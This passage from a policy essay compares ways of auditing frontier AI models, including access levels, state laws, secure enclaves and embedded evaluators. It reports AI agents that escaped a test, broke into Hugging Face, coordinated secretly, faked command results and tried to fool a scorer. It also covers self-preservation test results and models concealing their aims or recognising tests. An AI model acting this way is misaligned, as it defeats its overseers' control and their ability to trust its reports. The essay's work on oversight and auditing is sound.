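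The EU code requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Its glossary, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, defines this as access suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether that means best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to match, each including everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Standard in the code | When it might suit |
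|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, chain of thought, a version without refusal training, filters on or off, versions from earlier in training | Topics in the training data, instructions and tools given to the model, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Output probabilities, sampling settings, filter responses, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Detailed descriptions of internal test methods, settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
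| AL3 | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, full access to filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days | More innovative | Models whose release depends on the result |

The lowest level gives an evaluator much more than an ordinary customer gets. Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 today, and companies have provided parts of it. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes filter scores and details of how their safeguards work. The match to the code is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, and they warn that following best practice does not guarantee compliance.

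The code's definition of best practice is also a problem for anyone who wants deeper access, because it refers to the methods that the developers of these models accept as best. If they all limit outsiders to black-box testing, that remains best practice, much as Casper and colleagues feared. Apollo wants the EU to issue guidelines that define state-of-the-art access. It points out that the code already lists activations and gradients as part of adequate access for a developer's own evaluators, where appropriate. The European Commission's own evaluators are in a stronger position because its July 2026 regulation lets the Commission request the access that a developer's employees have.

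Information and time can't simply replace access to the model. Even with the full training data, an evaluator limited to queries would struggle to find a backdoor. Extra documents help little if evaluators lack time to read them, and new techniques take time to set up. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators given three weeks or less to rely on existing tests and find mainly obvious problems. A longer test can delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators have tested the wrong version.

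Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which falls short of even the lowest access level. AISI got an early version on 22 September 2025, and both organisations sent Anthropic preliminary findings on what the company called "fairly short notice". AISI found that the model acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Claude Sonnet 4 in its scenarios. It cautioned that such tests show differences between models, not how often the behaviour would occur in normal use. Anthropic said it found no significant differences between the version it shared and the one it released, but the evaluators could not check that claim either from the early version alone.

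### Looking beyond the finished model

By July 2026, Apollo Research no longer thought deep access to the finished model would be enough. A model might pursue hidden aims clumsily at first, when its chain of thought still revealed them, and later learn to conceal them. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, which Apollo published that month, therefore proposed that outsiders examine versions of the model from different points in training, the data used in between, and the developer's record of its decisions.

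The record of decisions matters because a developer can remove warning signs without removing their cause. If its staff notice alarming reasoning, they might train the model on examples of more reassuring reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but after many, the chain of thought may show no warning signs only because training has removed them. An auditor who saw only the final version would count their absence as evidence of safety.

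Apollo Research puts the chance that hidden aims would be easier to detect during training above 50%, but it is very uncertain. It plans to carry out assessments during training, so it has an interest in their becoming standard. In September 2026, it also argued that tests of a final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

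### What outside testing can still prove

Casper and colleagues accept that black-box testing can prove that a danger exists. If an auditor gets working instructions for a weapon from the public version of a model, the auditor has shown, without seeing any activations, that the model can produce them and that its safeguards have failed. The report by Amazon's researchers that led to the suspension of Fable 5 concerned a failure of this kind. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that some black-box attacks are competitive with white-box ones, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models. A regulator with few resources can therefore find serious problems, and a single one can justify action.

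Proponents of this view argue that black-box testing can't guarantee the absence of danger from a finite number of queries without additional assumptions. But if an auditor can assume that any serious fault would appear at a rate of at least one in 1,000 test requests, a few thousand clean results are strong evidence that the model has no such fault. The dispute is over whether anyone can justify that assumption for a rare fault, or for a model that may behave differently when tested.

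White-box methods also depend on assumptions. For example, an auditor who uses a probe trained on examples of lying must assume that it will detect the lies a model actually tells. Casper and colleagues call white-box and thorough outside-the-box access "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit. Researchers have worked out in detail how networks perform some simple tasks, but when Casper and colleagues' paper appeared, nobody had extended that kind of analysis to a whole frontier model.

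## The view that outside testing and legal powers are enough

Other auditors and legal scholars think a regulator can do most of its work without looking inside a model. Some argue that a system causes harm through its outputs, so an auditor should test those. Others want the law to focus on the company, because many risks come from how it tests, guards and uses its models. Together, these arguments suggest a cheap audit in which the regulator tests the product that customers get and uses legal powers to check what the developer did before selling it.

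### Looking for harm in the outputs

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, replied to Casper and colleagues in February 2024 with *Black box auditing is fine*, a post on the blog mathbabe. She answers five objections they had raised to black-box audits. She has in mind systems that make decisions about people, such as a health algorithm from the company Optum that treated black patients badly.

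Casper and colleagues objected that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter. O'Neil replies that she collects all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated real people, so she doesn't have to guess. This works for a hiring or credit algorithm that has already scored thousands of applicants, but a frontier model has no such history before its release.

After a model is released, its developer may keep records of users' conversations. In 10 million conversations, a fault that occurs once in a million would appear about ten times, and few auditors could send that many prompts themselves. Someone would still have to find those ten cases, and an automated screen that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000 would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. The auditor would also need the developer's records, which are a form of outside-the-box access.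 O'Neil gets her data from companies that cooperate or from regulators that insist on it, so her method needs more than an ordinary customer account.

Casper and colleagues also warned that a system can pass tests for discrimination and still reason badly. O'Neil doesn't mind how it reasons as long as it passes consistently, preferably on several different tests. Her approach is sensible for a lender whose future applicants resemble its past ones. It also works for common faults in a frontier model, such as a filter that often fails or advice that is worse for some groups of users. It offers little protection against rare but disastrous faults, or against a model that behaves well because it recognises the tests.

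Two other objections were that an outsider can't study a system's components separately and learns little about how to repair it. O'Neil accepts both points but thinks neither task belongs to an auditor, who only has to decide whether something is going wrong. An auditor who was also paid for repairs might go looking for problems to fix, or look only for fixable ones. Her argument carries over well to frontier models, because a regulator can order a developer to fix a dangerous product without knowing which component failed. The one important exception is a model that can give instructions for making a weapon, with only a separate filter blocking them. Anyone who steals the weights can leave out the filter, so the regulator needs to know which component blocks the instructions before it can judge the risk.

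O'Neil agrees that black-box methods for explaining a system's decisions are unreliable, because she thinks such explanations are almost always nonsense. Her criticism applies equally to a frontier model's account of its own reasoning, but less to probes, whose accuracy an auditor can measure.

### Examining the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. As an example, it suggests covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. It counts five to ten American firms at the frontier, so a regulator with few specialists could concentrate on them.

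Part of the case for this view is that models are hard to define in law. Many proposals cover a model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, became more capable by spending longer on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A law could instead cover any model with dangerous abilities, but that would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

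Some risks also come from a company's conduct or its combination of models, rather than from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. It might own one model that acts skilfully on its own and a weaker one that knows dangerous biology, which could be more dangerous together than separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of procedure can make a safe product risky overnight. This rarely happens to a drug that has already left the factory.

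They consider duties ranging from regular disclosures to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face, but don't choose among them. Options in between include requiring a company to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to its board, or to hire independent auditors for its riskiest decisions.

Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections. The first is that a company might split itself up to stay below the spending threshold. They reply that courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers. They admit that they have no very good answer for those developers, though they think the leading companies would still need special rules.

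Their argument gives a regulator good reason to examine security, staffing and decision-making, which takes little computing. Testing is still necessary, because their proposal might require a company to disclose dangerous new abilities, which somebody would have to measure.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group that advised the state, called a similar approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on putting California's law into practice, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and publish evidence because they have most of the expertise, while public bodies check their claims. The Carnegie report adds that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluations and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of the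 report's contributors have since joined organisations that the law affects, namely OpenAI, Anthropic and the California agency that receives incident reports.

### An audit without the weights

Suppose a developer has announced that it tested a new model's hacking ability before release and placed the model in the middle of three risk tiers. A regulator could begin with the company's safety framework, the document that describes how it assesses and limits serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers risk tiers, safeguards, security, incidents and who is responsible for what. The regulator could then check the company's publications to see whether it kept each promise, such as assigning a tier before release.

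The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, checked OpenAI's safety reports against the company's own commitments without access to its models or internal documents. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the company promised to place each new model in one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The watchdog found no tiers in the reports on three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It had published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, rating Astra's cyber abilities "critical". The Midas Project says this framework has no assessment for loss of control.

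The watchdog couldn't tell from public documents alone whether OpenAI had never assigned the tiers or had assigned them without publishing them. A regulator with the power to demand documents could find out by sending OpenAI one letter.

For the hacking claim, the auditor would ask for a list of every test run, with its date, the model version and whether the safeguards were on, and then choose which full records to read. If one record in ten contradicts the published result, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one that does. If only one in 50 does, the chance is about 45%. These figures hold only if the auditor picks the sample, because a developer could leave out the contradicting records.

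The list may be incomplete, so the auditor compares it with computing logs that the company keeps for other purposes. If the logs show twelve test runs and the published report covers nine, the auditor asks what happened in the other three. The auditor also separately interviews the people who ran the tests and the person who approved the release, and asks each whether the results arrived before the decision. These checks take little computing, but someone has to know which logs to ask for.

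Incident reports let an auditor check a company's claims without relying on the company's own tests. If a developer says its test systems are isolated and a model then escapes from one, the auditor has good reason to examine the developer's other security claims. An employee may also reveal a test or a warning that the company didn't disclose. Legal protection matters because employees are less likely to speak up if they expect to lose their jobs for it.

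Penalties for false statements support all of these steps. A developer that risks a large fine for lying has a reason to admit a problem, but only if it thinks the regulator might discover the lie.

The company can do some of the checking itself, through an internal audit team that is separate from the model's builders. That team can follow the work all year, while a regulator might visit for a week. The team still works for the company, so the regulator can't accept its findings unchecked, but rechecking a sample of them takes less effort than auditing from scratch.

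A regulator can also ask for a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue that its model won't help novices build a biological weapon because its tests revealed everything the model can do, its filters stop the dangerous answers, and nobody can steal the weights. If the argument depends on all three claims and the regulator is 90% confident in each, it should be only about 73% confident in the whole argument, assuming the claims are independent. A safety case makes weak points easier to find, so a regulator with two or three specialists can have them examine the weakest one.

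### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. Most of its duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

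New York's RAISE Act takes many of its definitions from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table compares SB 53 with the text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Subject | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
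| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which developers pay for |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Banned, unless made reasonably and in good faith | Same |
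| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for risk staff and an anonymous channel inside the company | No provisions |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required |
| New rules | Can accept equivalent federal reporting rules | Can add reporting and publication duties |

Both laws also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Early versions of the RAISE Act included outside audits and whistleblower protections, but the final version left them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A similar law in Illinois will require independent audits.

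SB 53 requires companies to publish summaries, but it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand the test results behind them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The attorney general does have other powers, including subpoenas. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that one was issued after the incidents with OpenAI's models. A subpoena issued after an incident can establish what went wrong, but comes too late to stop an unsafe release.

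The $1 million penalty is also small. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers, while the EU's maximum is 3%.

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that reduced the number of people the law protects. The new protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a serious danger to the public even if the company has broken no law. If the company retaliates, a court can award them legal fees. Once they show that their report contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove it would have acted anyway.

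Other employees are still protected by an older Californian law, which covers reports of lawbreaking. A large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks SB 53, so an engineer outside the safety team who learns that the company skipped a test promised in its framework can report it with protection. If the framework never included the test, the engineer may have no protection, even if the model is dangerous.

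### Whether OpenAI had to report the July break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Californian officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the law's disclosure and enforcement rules did not apply. The text of the law mostly supports these readings.

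SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines in four ways. Two of them require death or injury, caused either by tampering with or stealing a model's weights or by losing control of a model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but published accounts describe no injuries and no damage on that scale.

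The remaining definition leaves more room for argument. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes behaviour in a test designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so the exclusion may not apply. The agents escaped by exploiting a security flaw. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they also worked together through message boards without human involvement. A lawyer could dispute whether this was deception or simply hacking, and how much it added to the risk of catastrophe. The state's conclusion is therefore reasonable, though the definition's wording doesn't settle the matter.

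By contrast, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the same break-in, and OpenAI told the AI Office about it. They warn that the Act may not cover future incidents. New York's definition is the same as California's, so a similar break-in would probably fall outside its law too. New York's new office could close the gap by adding a reporting rule, while California would probably have to amend its law.

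OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. The company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that one technology executive thinks smaller competitors may struggle to pay for such safeguards, so OpenAI could gain from the rule. The proposal would still cover the stage in which the July break-in happened, when an outsider with an ordinary account can't test the model at all.

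### What documents leave out

A developer can choose what goes into its documents, and a regulator may never learn what the developer left out. Supporters of this view can reply that access to the model doesn't solve the problem, since a developer can also supply the wrong version, and a product can behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. To hide a failed test from an audit based on documents, a company has to keep its reports, its computing logs and what its staff say consistent. That is harder than editing one report, but it is a real obstacle only if the regulator can demand the logs and question the staff, and SB 53 provides for neither.

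Developers also write the rules they have to follow. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also operate independently for long periods. The company had explained this reading in the safety report it released with the model.

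Model Republic's newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a similar case at Elon Musk's company xAI. Its framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to models designed for coding.

These disputes show that published rules have some value, because without the rules the watchdog and the newsletter would have had nothing to compare the releases with. A regulator could also ask for definitions in advance, including which models a limit covers and who decides on exceptions. New York has made a small start by requiring frameworks to explain "in detail" how a company handles each subject. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail as one of the main choices California still has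 to make.

Someone must also judge whether the evidence is good. A lawyer can see that a company skipped a test, but may not notice that a test was too easy or that the testers gave up too early. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* finds that OpenAI's own proposal for federal rules depends on evaluation methods and qualified assessors that don't yet exist. A regulator can put the burden of proof on developers and, as New York will, charge them for its costs. It will still need a few people who can recognise a bad argument, though far fewer than it would need to run all the tests itself.

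A harder problem is that even honest documents contain only what the developer knows. A regulator can require a company to look for dangerous abilities and punish it for concealing them, but it can't punish a company for failing to report something its tests missed. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the public to go on relying on developers' own efforts for the foreseeable future, even if independent testing grows. If a model conceals an ability and those efforts miss it, the logs, the staff and the safety case may all indicate that the model doesn't have it.

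## The view that developers can grant deep access under controls

A developer's records can't reveal an ability that its own tests missed, so an outside auditor may have to examine the model itself. Developers are reluctant to hand over a copy of the weights, which are expensive to produce and would be dangerous if stolen. Supporters of structured access argue that an auditor can run agreed analyses without a copy, while the model stays on the developer's machines or on machines that neither side fully controls.

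Some people accept most of the case for deep access but deny that a developer must give up its secrets to provide it. Toby Shevlane proposed structured access in 2022 as an alternative to publishing models for anyone to download, and in 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager applied it to outside research on frontier models. Charnock and colleagues build on both proposals and think the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the risks, since other industries already protect secrets during inspections with document rooms, escorts and staff vetting.

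An auditor can get structured access by sending requests to a special interface, having its own code run next to the model, or sending people to the developer's offices.

### A research interface

The interface that customers use mostly takes in and returns text. A research interface would return more. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model internally distinguishes tests from ordinary use. The auditor sends 1,000 prompts of each kind and requests the activations from one layer. The developer's servers run the model and return them, and the auditor trains a probe on them. To look for a hidden skill, the auditor would instead upload training examples, and the developer would fine-tune a temporary copy of the model for the auditor to question. In both cases, the weights stay on the developer's servers.

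The auditor has to choose what to ask for, because the full record is very large. If a model has 100 layers and computes 10,000 numbers per layer for each token, a reply of 1,000 tokens produces a billion numbers, or about 2 gigabytes at two bytes each, and 2,000 replies produce 4 terabytes. Asking for only one layer, averaged over each reply, reduces the total to about 40 megabytes, which any laptop can handle.

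The developer does the expensive computing and would either absorb the cost or bill the auditor. The auditor's share of the computing can be very small. The probes that Goyal and colleagues trained to detect lies had at most 30,000 parameters, while the models they studied had at least 24 billion.

Charnock and colleagues describe the risks a developer takes in granting deep access. An outsider can use output probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, such as the size of its layers. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns ways around its safeguards, which would help criminals if they leaked. A malicious evaluator could use a version without refusal training to plan a cyberattack, and one who works for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Developers can respond with accounts that expire, access limited to what the task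 requires, and logs of everything an evaluator does, though the EU's rules let the Commission have such logging switched off.

Developers have offered some of this access, but none is publicly known to run an interface that gives outside auditors the activations of a closed frontier model. The developer would also have to add support for each new kind of analysis, so an auditor with an unusual idea might have to wait.

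An interface also leaves the auditor dependent on the developer's honesty, because the auditor can't see which model produced the results. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internals, especially the early layers, helped most in detecting this. However, they used small classifiers, and a developer who controls the interface could in principle falsify the activations too.

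### The auditor's code in a secure enclave

Developers can also read any test question sent through an interface. This is a problem even if they mean well, because questions that leak into training data inflate the next model's score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong signs of such leakage in about half of 31 models. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights so that it could keep its questions secret.

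Their solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The auditor sends in its questions and code, the developer sends in the weights, and neither sees what the other has sent. Before sending anything, both need proof of what software is running inside. They get it through a process called attestation:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
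2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. Each layer of software computes a hash of the next before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. The chip signs a report containing all the fingerprints.
4. The auditor supplies a random number that the report must include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
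5. The auditor compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects. If the source code is public, the auditor, or anyone it trusts, can rebuild the software and should get exactly the same fingerprints. The auditor sends its questions only if they all match.

The developer makes the same checks before sending the weights. Both sides then approve the code that will run, which is awkward when the code contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side black out the secret parts if a program confirms that those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. When the calculation finishes, the enclave releases the agreed result to one or both sides.

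Attestation shows which software ran, but it doesn't by itself establish that the developer supplied the weights of the model it sells. Establishing that would require the approved code to compute a fingerprint of the weights, and the auditor would need some way to compare that fingerprint with the product.

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, held the first trial with a government body, working with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They ran GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, on five questions from a biology dataset. The trial tested the method but protected no real secrets. In 2026, Google DeepMind ran a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave with one specialised chip. AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage directs, tested the model on questions that no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm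 and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Neither side in the AVERI test could verify everything. Google's code used some proprietary functions that the team considered too hard to replace, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect or restrict all of the code. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system exactly. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report, and Google owned both the model and the cloud. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) also notes that Google remains in the chain of trust. A regulator could reduce this problem by using another company's cloud. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or OpenMined, so their optimism about the method calls for some skepticism, but they are open about these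 gaps.

AVERI's staff judged the model's outputs, so this was a black-box test with secret questions. Code inside an enclave could in principle also read the model's activations, if the developer approved it. That would give auditors deeper access while keeping their questions secret, but nobody has reported doing it with a frontier model.

Whoever starts the enclave pays for it and gains only the ability to turn it off. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing needed for encryption below 5%. The largest models would still be expensive to run, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 chips like the pilot's just to hold its weights. The team found that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than computing did. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties to the 2024 trial had to be online at the same time.

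### METR's six days at OpenAI

Investigators on site can ask follow-up questions that no interface was designed to answer, and can talk to the people who know where the data is. The best-documented example followed the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit, to OpenAI for a planned two days at the end of July. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for two more days, and then another two.

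The two sides had agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, and whether they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded events after 13 July, although OpenAI has said its agents kept compromising the company's own systems after that date.

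The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from a board the agents had used to communicate, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited chains of thought. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use it either.

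Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so three people reading ten hours a day would have finished roughly one long transcript in six days. The team therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the attackers. METR found that the model made mistakes a reasonable human researcher would have avoided and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The team could not rule out that the model had lied.

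The investigation still found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart discovered the message board, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had at first reported that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Better protection of the answers would not have removed that motive. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had faked the results of commands, though all the cases METR noticed were small experiments.

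The team also checked whether OpenAI had given it everything relevant. It picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and estimated that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check could not reveal anything missing from both. It is still better evidence than a developer's assurance, and a regulator could copy the method with few resources.

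OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version had over 100 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR stated at the top of the report that, apart from the places it had marked, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR revised the structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, and admitted that its judgement during drafting had been affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. METR stands by its findings. They are more reliable on what the agents did than on how serious OpenAI's failures were, which the agreement kept the team from assessing.

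### The argument over embedded evaluators

METR's team visited temporarily, whereas an embedded evaluator stays and can watch the company make decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving such evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) dates the offer to 12 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day.

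Six days later AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories welcomed the pledges and set five conditions for taking the results seriously. Many of them work for organisations that might become embedded evaluators, so some of the conditions would also benefit them. The table compares the conditions with the terms of METR's visit, which preceded the letter.

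| Condition in the letter | METR's visit to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control, and accept no reward that depends on their findings | No payment, but about $400,000 of free model use; OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Several organisations with different expertise take part, and can say where they disagree | Two organisations worked as one team of three |
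| Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access; companies may redact only for listed reasons and for a limited time | METR published the scope, terms and limits; OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
| Companies can't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding is secure | METR worried that its report might discourage future invitations |
| Evaluators have the access of senior staff who do comparable work, including private conversations | Data on request, interviews with nine researchers, no direct access to OpenAI's data systems |

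Critics worry mainly that embedding leads to capture, where evaluators come to serve the company they are supposed to check. They may work beside its staff for months and need its goodwill to return the following year. METR's admission suggests that evaluators feel this pressure even during a short visit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot in which a company could withdraw partway through for any reason. The letter's supporters can reply that secure funding and several competing evaluators would make it harder for a company to punish any one evaluator. But these conditions protect an evaluator's income better than its access, since only a binding contract or a law could prevent a company from ending an inconvenient evaluation.

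The dispute over redaction is partly about what the public needs to know. Developers have legitimate secrets, and they might refuse all outside access if they had no right to protect them. The letter therefore allows redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. But OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for limiting the excerpts from the agents' reasoning and removing the context about the main model, so the letter's rules might have allowed the same redactions, though only for a limited time. The signatories also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to a company's board, which would at least get the full findings to people who can act on them. A regulator bound to confidentiality could also receive the full findings, even if the public couldn't.

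Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all. He notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so even sincere concern about safety comes with a large financial interest. Amodei has since moved some way towards this criticism, listing embedded evaluators among five elements of a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Legislation would answer part of Karpf's objection, provided someone other than the developers chose the evaluators and set their terms.

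Goyal and colleagues see a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. The letter's signatories instead describe embedding as a complement to broader access for independent researchers, since a handful of trusted organisations could share the same blind spots.

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and METR had published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which called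 for similar steps across the industry. Mowshowitz finds this plausible and hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to Altman's pledge.

Apollo Research had warned that embedded evaluations might not achieve much if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to prove or disprove specific safety claims and publish the results. Outsiders could then see which claims nobody had checked, which is hard to tell from a general report. Apollo now has its own agreement with OpenAI, so its own work can also be judged by these principles.

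### Whether a small regulator could use the access

Amodei offered access to independent organisations such as METR, but not to every government that might want to send inspectors. If developers did offer those governments access, a small regulator would find some arrangements much easier to use than others.

Singapore's pilot suggests that a national institute can already run a secret test in an enclave. It needs good questions, a lawyer, someone who can review code and, for a small model, one rented chip. A regulator also has an advantage in writing questions about its country's languages, laws and social tensions, which a foreign evaluator may not know well. For now, though, the regulator would only get a more trustworthy black-box test.

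With a research interface, regulators could afford the computing but would be short of expert judgement. One capable specialist could train a probe on a laptop, but would have to choose suitable examples, pick a layer and recognise when the probe had learned the wrong thing. A regulator without such a specialist might do more harm with access to activations than without it, because it could clear a model based on a probe that didn't work.

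An agency with three specialists would have to send all of them to match METR's team, and could not keep people permanently at several companies. It would also need computing to read the data, which for a job like METR's would cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's prices if the agency refused free credits from the company under investigation. Each visit would also take up the time of people running the company's own investigation.

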